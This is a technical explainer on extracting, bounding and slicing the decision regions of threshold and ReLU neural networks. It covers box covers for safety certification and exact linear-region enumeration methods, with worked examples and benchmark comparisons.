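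The triangle network shows how far the sigmoid and threshold versions can differ. If the output unit's total is changed to h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 2.5, the threshold network's output stays the same, because the total is still positive only when all three hidden units output 1. With sigmoid hidden units, the three outputs have to add up to at least 2.5. Inside the triangle, their sum is largest at the centre, (1/3, 1/3), where each hidden unit has a total of 1/3 and an output of 0.583, so the sum is only 1.75. Outside the triangle, the sum is also below 2.5, because at least one hidden output is below 0.5 and the other two are below 1. The sigmoid network therefore never outputs 1, while DIBA would still report the full triangle.

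Larger weights bring the two versions closer together. If we multiply all the hidden units' weights and biases by 10, their lines stay in place but each sigmoid rises ten times as steeply. The sigmoid network's decision region then nearly fills the triangle, with rounded corners. Along the diagonal from the corner (0, 0), the region begins at about (0.11, 0.11), so the threshold version still outputs 1 for the input (0.05, 0.05) while the sigmoid version outputs 0. Multiplying by 100 moves the start of the region to about (0.011, 0.011).

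The sigmoid version of a network can also have a decision region that the threshold version lacks. Suppose two hidden units receive total inputs of x and 2x. Both switch at x = 0, so as threshold units they always have the same output. As sigmoid units they output 0.73 and 0.88 at x = 1. If the output unit responds whenever the second output exceeds the first by at least 0.1, the sigmoid network has a decision region around x = 1 and the threshold network has none.

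Van den Berg (2016), in *Some Insights into the Geometry and Training of Neural Networks*, describes the hyperplane of a sigmoid unit as the centre of a soft transition zone, which narrows as the weights grow. If we take the zone to be where a standard sigmoid's output is between 0.01 and 0.99, the total there is between −4.6 and 4.6, so the zone extends 4.6/‖w‖ to each side of the hyperplane, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. When ‖w‖ is 10, that distance is 0.46, almost half the radius of the circle in Melnik and Pollack's example, so the zones of 80 such units would overlap across much of the circle.

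Soft zones can help a network form smooth regions. Van den Berg combines four sigmoid units to form a smooth circular region, and notes that approximating it with sharp half-spaces would take many more units. Treating his four units as threshold units would turn the circle into a shape with straight sides. Similarly, the corners and flat sides in Melnik and Pollack's plot of the circle network come from the threshold units that DIBA assumes, and the sigmoid network may have followed the circle more closely than the plot shows.

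Further hidden layers can widen the gap. Van den Berg shows that with sigmoid units that range from −1 to 1, a value of 1 shrinks to about 0.46 when it passes through another unit with a weight of 1, but only to 0.91 with a weight of 3. Threshold units don't cause this loss, so a deep sigmoid network with modest weights may behave quite differently from its threshold version.

The two versions are more likely to agree on inputs outside all the transition zones, because there the output unit receives nearly the same numbers from both. If most of the circle network's lines pass close to the circle, they spread apart further out, leaving more space between the zones. Large stray regions far from the origin would then be more likely than the small irregularities along the circle's edge to exist in the sigmoid network too.

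In their 2000 paper, Melnik and Pollack compare the decision regions that threshold and sigmoid networks can express. They don't report how often the threshold and sigmoid versions of each example network disagree in their online account of these networks, but anyone with the weights can estimate this by running both versions on the same inputs.

One way to avoid the gap is to train the threshold network directly. Khalife and colleagues give an algorithm that finds the weights with the lowest possible training error for a threshold network with any number of layers. For a fixed network, its running time is polynomial in the number of data points D, but the bound contains the factor Dᵏ, where k is the number of inputs times the number of units in the first hidden layer. For eight hidden units, two inputs and 1,000 points, as in the nine-region experiment, this factor is 1,000¹⁶, or 10⁴⁸. A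 simpler solution is to train with sigmoid units, replace them with threshold units, and deploy that version if it still performs well enough on the test data. DIBA's regions are then exact for the deployed network.

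## Bounding and slicing regions with hyper-rectangles

For a network with four inputs, DIBA returns a list of end points with four coordinates each, from which nobody can picture a shape. Melnik and Pollack therefore put an outer box around each region, read off its limits, and cut the region into smaller boxed pieces where they want more detail.

### Boxing and cutting a region

The vertices give the limits of an outer box even if the region is not convex, because any bounded shape with flat faces reaches its extreme coordinates at vertices. For ten inputs, the box has 20 limits, however many vertices the region has.

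If a region is unbounded in some direction, the analyst's bound on the input space limits it there. Pukowski and Lu (2023), in *SkelEx and BoundEx*, also start from such bounds and point out that most real data already have them, such as ages from 0 to 125 or pixel values from 0 to 255.

An analyst can read the limits of a box as a rule with one condition per input. For the triangle network, the conditions are 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1. The triangle fills only half of this square, so we may want a closer fit.

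Suppose we cut the triangle at x₁ = 0.5. The cut crosses two of its sides, at (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and these points become vertices of both pieces. The left piece has the vertices (0, 0), (0.5, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), so its box is 0.5 wide and 1 high. The right piece has the vertices (0.5, 0), (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), and its box is 0.5 wide and 0.5 high. The total area of the boxes drops from 1 to 0.75.

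A second cut, at x₂ = 0.5, divides the left piece into a square and a smaller triangle. The boxes' total area stays at 0.75, but the square fills its box, so its two conditions now guarantee the answer 1. The other two pieces are half-size copies of the original triangle, and we can repeat the same cuts on them. With m equal intervals on each axis, the triangle occupies m(m + 1)/2 boxes with a total area of (m + 1)/(2m), which is 0.625 for four intervals and 0.5625 for eight. Doubling m halves the excess over the triangle's true area of 0.5.

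The cuts divide the input space into cells, and a non-convex region can have several separate pieces in one cell. Each piece then has its own box.

### What an outer box rules out

The outer boxes of different outputs can overlap even though their regions cannot. Suppose a network has two inputs, each ranging from 0 to 1, and outputs A when x₁ + x₂ is below 1 and B otherwise. Each region is a triangle covering half the square, and its outer box is the whole square. The rules for A and B therefore have identical conditions, and every input satisfies both.

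An input that satisfies the rule for A may thus get the answer B. But an input outside all the boxes for A cannot get the answer A, because every point of a region lies in the region's outer box. For example, if a network controls a valve and no box for the answer "open" includes a pressure above 5, the network never opens the valve above that pressure within the bounds of the analysis.

A box or other shape used to search for errors should cover too much rather than too little. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) describes a method that looks for states where a network violates the conditions for a safety proof, then trains the network on them. The method checks each sampled state exactly before using it, so including harmless states only wastes samples, while a violation outside the search area would go uncorrected.

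Bewley and Lawry avoid overlaps by fitting a decision tree, which divides the space into boxes that share only their sides. They applied it to a simulated vehicle on a straight road. One rule explains an acceleration of 0.001 by a position between 1.1 and 1.32 and a speed between 0.021 and 0.045. Each state satisfies only one such rule. They fitted the tree to 10,000 observations of the vehicle, so the rules describe the tree exactly but the vehicle's controller only approximately. DIBA's regions, by contrast, are exact for the threshold network, and the boxes only approximate those regions.

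### A sphere in four dimensions

Melnik and Pollack's four-dimensional sphere network had to recognise points inside a sphere centred on the origin. The outer box of its decision region has these limits:

| Input | Lower limit | Upper limit | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | −4.45 | 6.47 | 10.92 |
| x₂ | −5.79 | 6.01 | 11.80 |
| x₃ | −3.90 | 7.39 | 11.29 |
| x₄ | −7.93 | 6.07 | 14.00 |

This region extends 7.93 in one direction but only 3.90 in another, whereas a ball centred on the origin would extend equally far in all eight directions. The box alone therefore shows that the network learned a lopsided shape.

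The box can also prove that the network misclassifies particular points. If the target sphere had a radius of 5, the point (0, 0, −4.5, 0) would lie inside the sphere but outside the box. The network would misclassify it unless a separate region contained it.

We learn much less from the box about the shape of the region inside it. The box's volume is about 20,400. An ellipsoid that touched all its sides would have a volume of about 6,300, but a region made of a few long spikes could have the same bounding box and almost no volume.

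Melnik and Pollack also plotted two projections of the region, which looked even less like a sphere than their three-dimensional network's region. They speculated that learning is harder in higher dimensions, which promote more complex regions and more stray ones. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because both networks had 100 hidden units, and it takes more flat faces to approximate a sphere equally well in four dimensions than in three.

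### How much of its box a region fills

Even if the network learned a ball perfectly, the outer box would be a loose bound. A ball of radius 1 in d dimensions has volume π^(d/2)/Γ(d/2 + 1), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The outer box has sides of length 2, so its volume is 2ᵈ. In four dimensions, the ball's volume is π²/2, or about 4.93, and the box's is 16, so the ball fills 31% of the box, compared with 0.25% in ten dimensions.

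This is because a box has 2ᵈ corners and the ball reaches none of them. In ten dimensions, each corner is √10, or about 3.16, from the centre, while the ball's radius is 1.

Cutting each axis once through the middle does not help, because each piece of the ball still spans a full cell. The next table shows the results for four equal intervals per axis, where we count only the cells the ball enters and shrink each box to fit its piece.

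| Inputs | Share of a single outer box filled | Boxes with four intervals per axis | Share of those boxes filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 16 | 89% |
| 3 | 52% | 64 | 74% |
| 4 | 31% | 240 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 180,224 | 5.8% |

So with ten inputs, most of the volume of the 180,224 boxes is still outside the ball. Other shapes can fill even less of their bounding box. If we extend the triangle to d inputs, so that all inputs are at least 0 and their sum is at most 1, the region fills 1/d! of its box, which is 4.2% with four inputs and about one part in 3.6 million with ten.

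Villani and Schoots (2023), in *Any Deep ReLU Network is Shallow*, used boxes to summarise linear regions. They trained a ReLU network with hidden layers of five, seven and four units on two flower measurements from the standard Iris dataset. All the test points fell in five linear regions, and they drew the smallest box round each region.

They describe the boxes as coarse explanations that become less faithful as the number of dimensions increases. A box still shows roughly where a region lies and how large it is compared with the others, and it takes far fewer numbers to specify than the region's hyperplanes. The box around a decision region can hide holes and branches, but a linear region has neither because it is always convex.

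### A stock-index region in 23 pieces

Cutting can reveal some of what a single box hides. Melnik and Pollack demonstrated this with a network that predicted whether the S&P 500, an index of American share prices, would on average rise or fall in the following month. It had 40 hidden units and three inputs:

- the percentage change in the index over the past month
- the difference between the interest rates on 10-year and 3-month US Treasury debt
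- the difference between the interest rates on corporate bonds with the credit ratings AAA and BAA

The training data ran from 1953 to 1994, and the network predicted more than 80% of them correctly.

Melnik and Pollack found 28 decision regions in the part of the input space that contained the data. All but five had boxes with a volume below 1. These volumes depend on the units of the inputs. If we wrote interest rates in hundredths of a percentage point, the same boxes would have volumes up to 10,000. The share of the input space that each box takes up, or the number of months in it, would be easier to interpret.

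One region's bounding box covered the whole space, so its rule excluded nothing. Melnik and Pollack cut this region into 23 pieces with three planes, each through the middle of one input's range.

Counting the pieces can prove that a region is not convex. Each cell is a box and therefore convex, and the intersection of two convex shapes is convex, so a convex region has at most one piece in each cell. One cut per axis makes 2ᵈ cells, which limits a convex region to 2ᵈ pieces, or eight with three inputs. The stock-index region had 23, so it cannot be convex. At least one cell must contain three or more separate pieces, because two in every cell would make only 16.

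Melnik and Pollack thought the 23 pieces suggested a high degree of concavity and possibly an irregular branching structure. But the number of pieces depends on where the cuts fall, so it doesn't establish the degree of concavity by itself. For example, if a block has ten shallow ripples on its nearly flat top, a horizontal cut through the ripples leaves 11 pieces, the ten crests and the body, while a cut lower down leaves only two. The volumes of the pieces would distinguish ripples from real branches.

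This network had only three inputs, so Melnik and Pollack could also plot the regions, and the plot showed the small, irregular shapes that made them doubt the network. With 28 regions for at most about 500 months of data, the network does seem to have fitted individual months. However, in their online account they report no test on later months, which would have been more direct evidence.

### A vowel region in ten pieces

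Melnik and Pollack trained two networks to distinguish the vowel in "had" from ten other vowel sounds, using data that described each sound by ten numbers derived from its acoustics. One network received the first two numbers and classified over 86% of its training cases correctly, while the other received the first four and classified over 91% correctly. The four-input network's decision regions could not be plotted directly.

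These rates are hard to judge, because a network that never recognised "had" would still be right 90.9% of the time if the 11 vowels were equally common in the training data.

Melnik and Pollack were more interested in one difficult part of the input space, where both networks classified every training case correctly. The two-input network had many separate decision regions there, while the four-input network had only one. When they cut that single region once along each axis, it split into ten pieces. The same cuts could split a convex region into as many as 16, so they took the result to suggest only slight concavity.

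This inference doesn't work. More than 16 pieces would have proved that the region was not convex, but 16 or fewer are compatible with almost any shape. For example, in a plane where both inputs run from −2 to 2, a ring centred on (1, 1) with an outer radius of 0.6 lies entirely in one of the four cells that the cuts at zero make. It therefore counts as one piece, although its hole makes it non-convex.

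If the cuts go through the middle of a region's outer box, the region cannot lie entirely in one cell, but counting pieces is still a weak test of convexity. An L-shaped region made of three equal squares falls into three pieces, fewer than the four allowed for a convex shape, and a ring falls into exactly four. A thin straight rod along the diagonal is convex but falls into only two. The ten pieces do show that the vowel region missed at least six of the 16 cells.

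A better test would look inside the pieces by connecting pairs of vertices with straight lines and checking for points on the lines where the network gives a different answer. One such point would prove that the region is not convex. For the L-shape, a line between the ends of its two arms contains such a point.

Most of the pieces' boxes spanned the whole range of the first two inputs and were limited only in the third and fourth. Melnik and Pollack concluded that these pieces did not depend on the first two inputs, and that the network was using the extra inputs to form a more regular region.

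That may be right, but we cannot establish it from outer boxes. For example, a narrow diagonal strip where x₁ and x₂ differ by less than 0.1 spans the whole range of both inputs. Judging by its outer box, neither input matters, yet we need both to tell whether a point is in the strip. To show that an input doesn't matter within a piece, we would have to change that input for points inside the piece and find that the answer never changes. An inner box that spans the input's whole range would prove this for the points it contains.

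Having one region instead of many does not necessarily mean that the network's solution is simpler. Two regions that are separate when there are two inputs can join through a third or fourth input, and the single region in four dimensions could be as contorted as the separate ones in two.

### The price of resolution

A closer look at the vowel region would require more cuts. With m intervals on each of d axes, the input space has mᵈ cells. Ten intervals per axis make 10,000 cells with four inputs, which is easy to compute, but ten billion with ten inputs. If every cell contained a piece of the region, storing the limits of the boxes at eight bytes per number would take 1.6 terabytes, and there would be too many rules for anyone to read.

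We need far fewer boxes if we cut only those that the region's boundary crosses. In the triangle example, the triangle fills the corner box, so cutting that box further would not tighten the fit. If we keep each filled box whole and cut only the half-filled ones, we have 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 boxes after k rounds instead of m(m + 1)/2, where m = 2ᵏ. After ten rounds, that is 2,047 boxes rather than 524,800, and they cover exactly the same area.

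The relative saving is smaller when there are many inputs. The boundary of a region has d − 1 dimensions, so a boundary that crosses the whole input space typically passes through at least mᵈ⁻¹ cells. With ten inputs and ten intervals per axis, this is still about a billion cells.

Often we need detail in only one place. The four-dimensional sphere network's region extends surprisingly far along x₄, to −7.93. To locate this bulge, we can cut the region at x₄ = −6 and draw a bounding box around the part beyond the cut. The box's other limits show the range of x₁, x₂ and x₃ within the bulge. If that part consists of several separate pieces, each gets its own box. This takes only one cut, however many inputs the network has.

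### Thin boxes and planar slices

With three inputs, the layer of a region between two bounds on one input shrinks to a planar slice as the bounds meet. With more inputs, we need a box that is thin in all but two directions to get a planar slice. For example, the part of the four-dimensional unit ball where x₃ and x₄ are both between 0.49 and 0.51 extends to a radius of 0.721 in the other two inputs. As the bounds meet at 0.5, it becomes a disc with a radius of 0.707.

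Slicing is especially simple when the regions are boxes, as in the decision tree that Bewley and Lawry fitted to the lunar lander. They choose two of the eight inputs to plot and fix the other six. They keep every box whose limits contain all six fixed values and draw it as a rectangle, using its limits for the two plotted inputs. This only requires comparing numbers. If changing only the two plotted inputs would have changed the lander's action, the plot also shows how large a change was needed.

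This picture is clear but covers little of the input space. With ten inputs, a box limited to a tenth of the range in eight of them contains one hundred-millionth of the space, and a plane contains none of its volume, so either can easily miss a region.

### Box covers that adapt to the network

Recent methods use adaptive cutting to find the inputs for which a network satisfies a stated property, such as never choosing to drive forward when an obstacle is ahead. Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023), in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, call such inputs safe. Their method, ε-ProVe, needs no list of vertices. It starts with one box that contains all the inputs in question and proceeds as follows:

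1. Run the network on 3,500 random points in the box.
2. If all the outputs are safe, store the box as safe. If all are unsafe, store it as unsafe.
3. Otherwise, cut the box in two and treat each part in the same way, until the boxes reach a minimum size.

The method leaves out any box that is still mixed at the minimum size, so the safe boxes lie almost entirely inside the safe set. An outer box instead surrounds a region.

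For a network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to find 335 safe boxes, which covered 78.5% of the input space. An exact method took 234 minutes and found that 79.1% of the space was safe, so the boxes missed less than 1% of the safe inputs.

Marzari and colleagues also tested a robot navigation network with 22 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units. The method took 60.6 seconds to find 545 boxes, which covered 64.72% of the space. Simple random sampling estimated the safe share at 67.59% in only 0.6 seconds, but it doesn't show where the safe inputs are.

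Cutting each of the 22 axes just once would make over four million cells, so the small number of boxes suggests that the safe set was fairly simple. It doesn't show that the method can resolve any shape with 22 inputs, because Marzari and colleagues allowed at most 18 successive cuts, which left every box spanning the original range of at least four inputs.

The guarantee is statistical. If only 99.5% of a box were safe, the probability that 3,500 random points would all be safe is 0.995³⁵⁰⁰, or about one in 40 million. Marzari and colleagues can therefore be 99.9% confident that at least 99.5% of every box is safe, even with thousands of boxes. They also used an exact method to check all 252 boxes for another two-input network. Only two boxes contained unsafe inputs, which made up less than 0.05% of each. An attacker could still find those inputs by searching for them.

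The method also guarantees that its boxes cover a minimum fraction of the safe set, but this guarantee weakens quickly as inputs are added. If the safe set consists of boxes whose sides are all at least k times the minimum length, the method covers at least ((k − 2)/k)ᵈ of it, where d is the number of inputs. For k = 10, this is 64% with two inputs but only 0.7% with 22. For the navigation network, sampling gave an estimated coverage of about 96%, far above the guaranteed minimum.

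The number of boxes depends heavily on the choice of cuts. On an aircraft collision avoidance network, cutting along a randomly chosen axis produced between 22,853 and 31,515 boxes, while cutting along the longest side produced between 1,613 and 3,540, depending on the position of the cut. Placing the cut where it best separated safe samples from unsafe ones gave the best compromise between speed and number of boxes, producing 2,462 boxes in 26.9 seconds.

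*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) also gives a procedure that cuts each box at a random position along its longest side. It cuts every box in each round, so the number of boxes doubles, and 20 rounds turn one box into more than a million. This is simpler than deciding which boxes need further cuts, but it cuts boxes in uniform areas as often as boxes on the boundary.

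A cover can also use far fewer boxes if the boxes are allowed to overlap. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2025), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, fit many small decision trees to 20,000 random inputs and the network's outputs. Their method, RF-ProVe, collects the boxes in which every sampled input has the desired output, then tests them with new samples and discards any that fail. They compared it with ε-ProVe and with PREMAP, which proves that its boxes contain no inputs with a different output. On DubinsRejoin, an aerospace control task, they set each method a target of covering 90% of the inputs with the desired output.

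| Method | Boxes | Coverage | Wrong points in the boxes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0% | 656 s |
| ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

Only RF-ProVe reached the target, and it needed the second round of samples to do so. Without that round, 3.4% of the points in the boxes were wrong. Each box comes from a tree with at most five successive cuts, so its rule uses at most five inputs. The 136 rules are therefore short enough to read, but keeping them short means allowing a few wrong points.

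In tests on artificial data with up to 30 inputs, RF-ProVe's coverage stayed above 75% and its error below 5%. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues did not test it on images, partly because images lack the meaningful inputs that make boxes useful for safety analysis. An engineer can check a limit on an aircraft's speed, for example, but can learn almost nothing about what a picture shows from a limit on one pixel's brightness.

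## Extracting regions from ReLU networks, and what it costs

DIBA does not work on a ReLU network, because the network's decision boundary need not follow any hidden unit's hyperplane. A program can still extract the decision regions exactly, because the input space divides into linear regions where no unit switches on or off and the network computes a single affine function. The program can list these regions one by one and work out which answers the network gives in each.

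### One affine map for each on/off pattern

A ReLU unit is on when its weighted total is positive and off when it outputs zero. Once we know which units are on, we can replace each ReLU with multiplication by 1 if it is on or 0 if it is off.

Suppose a network has two hidden layers. Let W₁, W₂ and W₃ be the weight matrices of the two hidden layers and the output layer, and b₁, b₂ and b₃ their biases. Let D₁ be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each unit in the first hidden layer that is on and a 0 for each that is off, and let D₂ be the same for the second. The first hidden layer then outputs D₁(W₁x + b₁). Feeding this through the other layers gives the output Mx + c, where

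M = W₃D₂W₂D₁W₁

c = W₃D₂(W₂D₁b₁ + b₂) + b₃

Each additional hidden layer adds one weight matrix and one diagonal matrix to the product.

The ReLU version of the triangle network has one hidden layer, so M = W₂D₁W₁ and c = W₂D₁b₁ + b₂. The rows of W₁ are (−1, −1), (0, 1) and (1, 0), and b₁ is (1, 0, 0). The network's answer is 1 when 2 minus the sum of the hidden outputs is positive, so W₂ is (−1, −1, −1) and b₂ is 2. Beyond the corner (1, 0), only the third unit is on, so D₁ keeps only the third row of W₁. This gives M = (−1, 0) and c = 2, so the network computes 2 − x₁ there.

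The pattern also determines where this formula applies. The first two units are off where x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≤ 0, and the third is on where x₁ > 0. The last condition is redundant because it follows from the other two.

A network with more than two possible answers usually computes a score for each and gives the answer with the highest score. Within a linear region, the score for answer i is mᵢ·x + cᵢ, where mᵢ is the i-th row of M. Answer i has a higher score than answer j where

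(mᵢ − mⱼ)·x + cᵢ − cⱼ > 0

This is a single linear inequality. With ten answers, we add nine such inequalities to those of the linear region to get the part of the region where answer i has the highest score. This part is convex and may be empty.

In the example, beyond the corner (1, 0), the network assigns class 1 only where 2 − x₁ is positive. The part of the decision region there is a triangle with vertices (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, −1). The part in the linear region beyond the slanted edge is a quadrilateral with vertices (1, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, 1). The two parts share the side from (1, 0) to (2, 0), so they belong to the same decision region. Joining all seven parts along their shared sides gives the hexagon.

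This step requires the shapes of the regions as well as their on/off patterns. *Algorithmic Determination of the Combinatorial Structure of the Linear Regions* proves that two networks can have the same set of patterns but decision boundaries with different topologies.

### Cutting the input space layer by layer

The remaining problem is to find the patterns that occur. Stargalla and colleagues describe a small network with inputs x and y and two hidden layers of three units each. The six units have 64 conceivable patterns, but only seven occur, and five of those fill an area.

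The first hidden layer of this network outputs a = max(0, x), b = max(0, y) and c = max(0, −y). Its units switch on the lines x = 0 and y = 0, which cut the plane into four quadrants. One unit in the second layer computes b − a − c before its ReLU. In the top right quadrant this equals y − x, so the unit switches along the diagonal y = x. In the top left quadrant it equals y, which is positive there, and in the two lower quadrants it is negative. The other two units in the second layer switch only on the line y = 0. The second layer therefore cuts only the top right quadrant, which makes five linear regions in total.

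In layer-by-layer subdivision, the boundary of a unit in a deeper layer is flat within each region of the previous layer but differs from region to region. The whole boundary therefore looks like a folded sheet that bends where it crosses the boundaries of earlier units.

Robinson and colleagues store a list of inequalities and an affine map for each region. For each unit in the next layer, they solve a linear program (an optimisation problem with linear constraints) to check whether the unit's boundary crosses the region. If it does, they make two copies of the list, adding the new inequality to one and its reverse to the other. They also keep each region as it was before cutting in a tree. If a boundary misses a region, it misses every piece of that region, so they can skip checking the pieces.

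They tested the method on randomly initialised networks with up to four inputs and three layers. The largest had 31,835 linear regions, and extracting them took about a minute on a six-core desktop. The running time was roughly proportional to the number of regions.

Robinson and colleagues also trained a network with two inputs and hidden layers of 15 and 5 units to predict the motion of a pendulum. It had 116 linear regions, many of them tiny and squeezed between nearly parallel boundaries. They found that these small regions contributed little to the shape of the output. A complete list of regions can therefore include many that barely affect the output.

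### Cutting edges instead of regions

Cutting each region separately repeats work. With d inputs, 2ᵈ⁻¹ regions typically meet at an edge, or 128 regions with eight inputs. If a new boundary crosses that edge, the program finds the same crossing once for each region.

Berzins (2023), in *Polyhedral Complex Extraction from ReLU Networks using Edge Subdivision*, avoids this by storing only vertices and edges. The method starts with the edges of a bounded input space and repeats five steps for each unit:

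1. Run the network on all the current vertices.
2. Note whether the unit's total is positive or negative at each one.
3. Find the edges whose ends have opposite signs.
4. Place a new vertex where the total is zero on each of these edges, and split the edge there.
5. Connect any two new vertices that lie on the same two-dimensional face.

We can find a side of the hexagon with these steps by treating the network's output, 2 − s, as the last unit. With bounds of −3 and 3, one edge runs from (1, 0), where the output is 1, to (3, 0), where it is −1. The output changes linearly along the edge, so it is zero halfway, and the new vertex is (2, 0). Another edge runs from (1, 0) to (3, −2), where the output is also −1, so its new vertex is (2, −1). Both vertices lie on the linear region beyond the corner (1, 0), so the segment between them is one side of the hexagon.

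These steps suit a graphics processor, and Berzins's program handles millions of vertices and edges in seconds. It was on average 20 times faster than a program that cuts two-dimensional regions, but Berzins considers it impractical for more than eight inputs, even with small networks.

If we want only the decision boundary, we can avoid much of this work. An edge can't contribute to the boundary if all later units have the same signs at both ends. In a network with two inputs and 100 hidden units that represented the outline of a rabbit, skipping such edges reduced the final number of edges from 2,576 to 228.

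### Crossing from one region to the next

Another approach starts in one linear region and explores its neighbours. Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperlyve*, use it in a program of the same name, which they built to prove that control systems are stable. Hyperlyve first explores the regions of the first hidden layer:

1. Choose a starting region and record its on/off pattern.
2. For each facet of the region, switch the unit whose hyperplane forms the facet, along with any other units that share this hyperplane. This gives the pattern on the other side.
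3. If the pattern is new, record it and reverse the inequality for the crossed facet. Then solve a small linear program to find the largest ball that fits inside the new region.
4. If the ball's radius is practically zero, discard the region. Otherwise, compute its facets and vertices and add it to the queue.
5. Take the next region from the queue and return to step 2, until the queue is empty.

Inside each of these regions, the units of the second hidden layer have flat boundaries again, so Hyperlyve repeats the search there without crossing the region's outer facets. It does the same for each later hidden layer.

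In the triangle network, suppose the search starts inside the triangle, where all three units are on, written as 111. Crossing the three sides gives 011, 101 and 110. The search then reaches 001 and 010 from 011, and 100 from 101, for a total of seven regions. The region 001 lies beyond the corner (1, 0), and the third unit's line, x₁ = 0, is not one of its facets. The search therefore doesn't switch that unit there, which would give the impossible pattern 000. The same happens at the other two corners.

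Different regions of one layer have no subregions in common, so separate processor cores can search them without comparing lists. Hyperlyve also works when many hyperplanes meet at one point, a case that some other programs assume never happens.

The list is exact only up to the tolerance in step 4, because Hyperlyve drops any region too thin to contain the smallest permitted ball. A thin region has little volume, but an attacker could still use an input in it if the network's output were wrong there. Yarbrough and colleagues prove that the search finds every linear region, but the proof doesn't account for this tolerance.

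### Equivalent decision trees

We can also arrange the linear regions as a decision tree. Each node tests whether one unit is on, and the results along a branch make up an on/off pattern. The leaf at the end of the branch holds the affine map for that pattern. This tree gives the same output as the network for every input, unlike a tree fitted to the network's past outputs.

Aytekin proposed this conversion in 2022. A full tree for n hidden units has 2ⁿ leaves, or about 10¹⁵ for 50 units, although most of these leaves may be impossible to reach. Logemann and Veith's *Analyzing Exact Output Regions of Reinforcement Learning Policy Neural Networks* uses an algorithm called NN2EQCDT, which leaves out unreachable branches as it builds the tree. Before adding a node, the algorithm solves a linear program to check whether any input within the bounds satisfies all the conditions on the branch. If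 none does, it omits the node and everything below it.

The triangle network's full tree has eight leaves. When the first two units are off, the third is always on, so the algorithm leaves out the leaf where all three are off. The remaining seven leaves correspond to the seven linear regions.

Researchers at TU Dortmund developed a related representation called typed affine decision structures. These also test linear conditions and end in affine functions, but they can share identical parts instead of repeating them. They can also be added and subtracted, so one can compute exactly where two networks differ.

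A pruned tree still needs a leaf for every linear region, so pruning helps only when there are few regions. A network with many inputs can have few regions, so we can't judge how hard it is to analyse from its number of inputs alone. Logemann and Veith analysed a controller that received ten voltages from a simulated power grid and set two outputs. Within the range of voltages in the simulation, its equivalent tree reduced to two regions, and almost all the simulated data fell in one of them.

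### How many regions to expect

With one hidden layer, the linear regions are the cells between the units' hyperplanes. For n hyperplanes in d dimensions, the largest possible number of cells is

C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

We can derive this as we did for lines in a plane. The existing hyperplanes divide a new hyperplane into pieces, and each piece cuts one cell in two. These pieces are the cells of an arrangement in d − 1 dimensions, so we can calculate the count for d dimensions from the count for d − 1. With 50 units, the maximum is 1,276 for two inputs and 2,369,936 for five. If the hyperplanes are in general position, the number of cells in the whole input space equals this maximum.

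Each further layer can cut every region again. A network with five inputs and six layers of 50 units could in principle produce up to 2,369,936⁶, or about 10³⁸, linear regions.

Actual networks have far fewer regions. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) trained small networks to distinguish three clusters of points, then listed all their regions over the whole input space. The table shows the average number of regions for networks with hidden layers of 16 units.

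| Hidden layers | Regions with four inputs | Regions with five inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,517 | 6,885 |
| 2 | 42,243 | 269,000 |
| 3 | 223,000 | 1,780,000 |
| 4 | 624,000 | 5,030,000 |

The counts for one layer match the formula. With five inputs, each additional layer could have multiplied the number of regions by up to 6,885, but the fourth layer multiplied it by only 2.8. Most new boundaries evidently do not cross most of the existing regions.

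However, the number of inputs remains a serious obstacle. Gaines and Bi also tried to list the regions of a network with 128 hidden units that predicted California house prices from eight inputs. They stopped after eight million regions, with the list still incomplete. For the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, they analysed only the last layers of each network, treating five or ten internal values as the inputs, so the resulting regions don't directly show which images get which answer.

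Berzins mentions a network for recognising handwritten digits that had 784 inputs, only 22 hidden units and millions of linear regions. Counting the regions took tens of hours on a server.

### The Hyperlyve benchmarks

In November 2026, Yarbrough and colleagues compared Hyperlyve with RPM (by Vincent and Schwager) and Relucent (by Gaines and Bi), which also produce exact lists of inequalities. They used a 64-core processor and stopped each run after an hour. The table below shows five of their eight networks.

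| Network | Inputs | Hidden units | Regions | RPM | Relucent | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 2 | 1,064 | 280,217 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 77.6 s |
| Stanford Bunny (3D shape) | 3 | 48 | 31,168 | 97.2 s | 71.5 s | 5.2 s |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 5 | 300 | 39,835 | 350.2 s | 1,212.3 s | 8.0 s |
| LunarLander (landing control) | 8 | 128 | 734 | 3.8 s | 36.5 s | 4.6 s |
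| Rejoin RL (aerospace control) | 8 | 512 | 6,370,164 | over 1 hour | over 1 hour | 940.2 s |

Yarbrough and colleagues say that Hyperlyve is over 150 times faster than competing tools, a figure that comes from comparing it with Relucent on ACAS Xu. On the same network, Hyperlyve was about 44 times faster than RPM. On each of three networks with fewer than 1,000 regions, Hyperlyve took 4.6 seconds and one of the other programs was slightly faster. Hyperlyve is therefore faster only when there are many regions.

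The counts apply only within a bounded domain, and Yarbrough and colleagues don't state the bounds they used for these networks. These results therefore don't show that we can map a whole network with eight inputs in 16 minutes.

We can estimate how much the bounds leave out. The first hidden layer of the ACAS Xu network has 50 units and five inputs, so if its hyperplanes are in general position, that layer alone divides the whole input space into 2,369,936 regions. Later layers can only add more, so the 39,835 regions in the benchmark are at most 1.7% of the total.

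Rejoin RL's first layer has 256 units and eight inputs, which gives about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ regions, or 66 million times as many as Hyperlyve listed. Listing them all at the benchmark's speed would take about 2,000 years.

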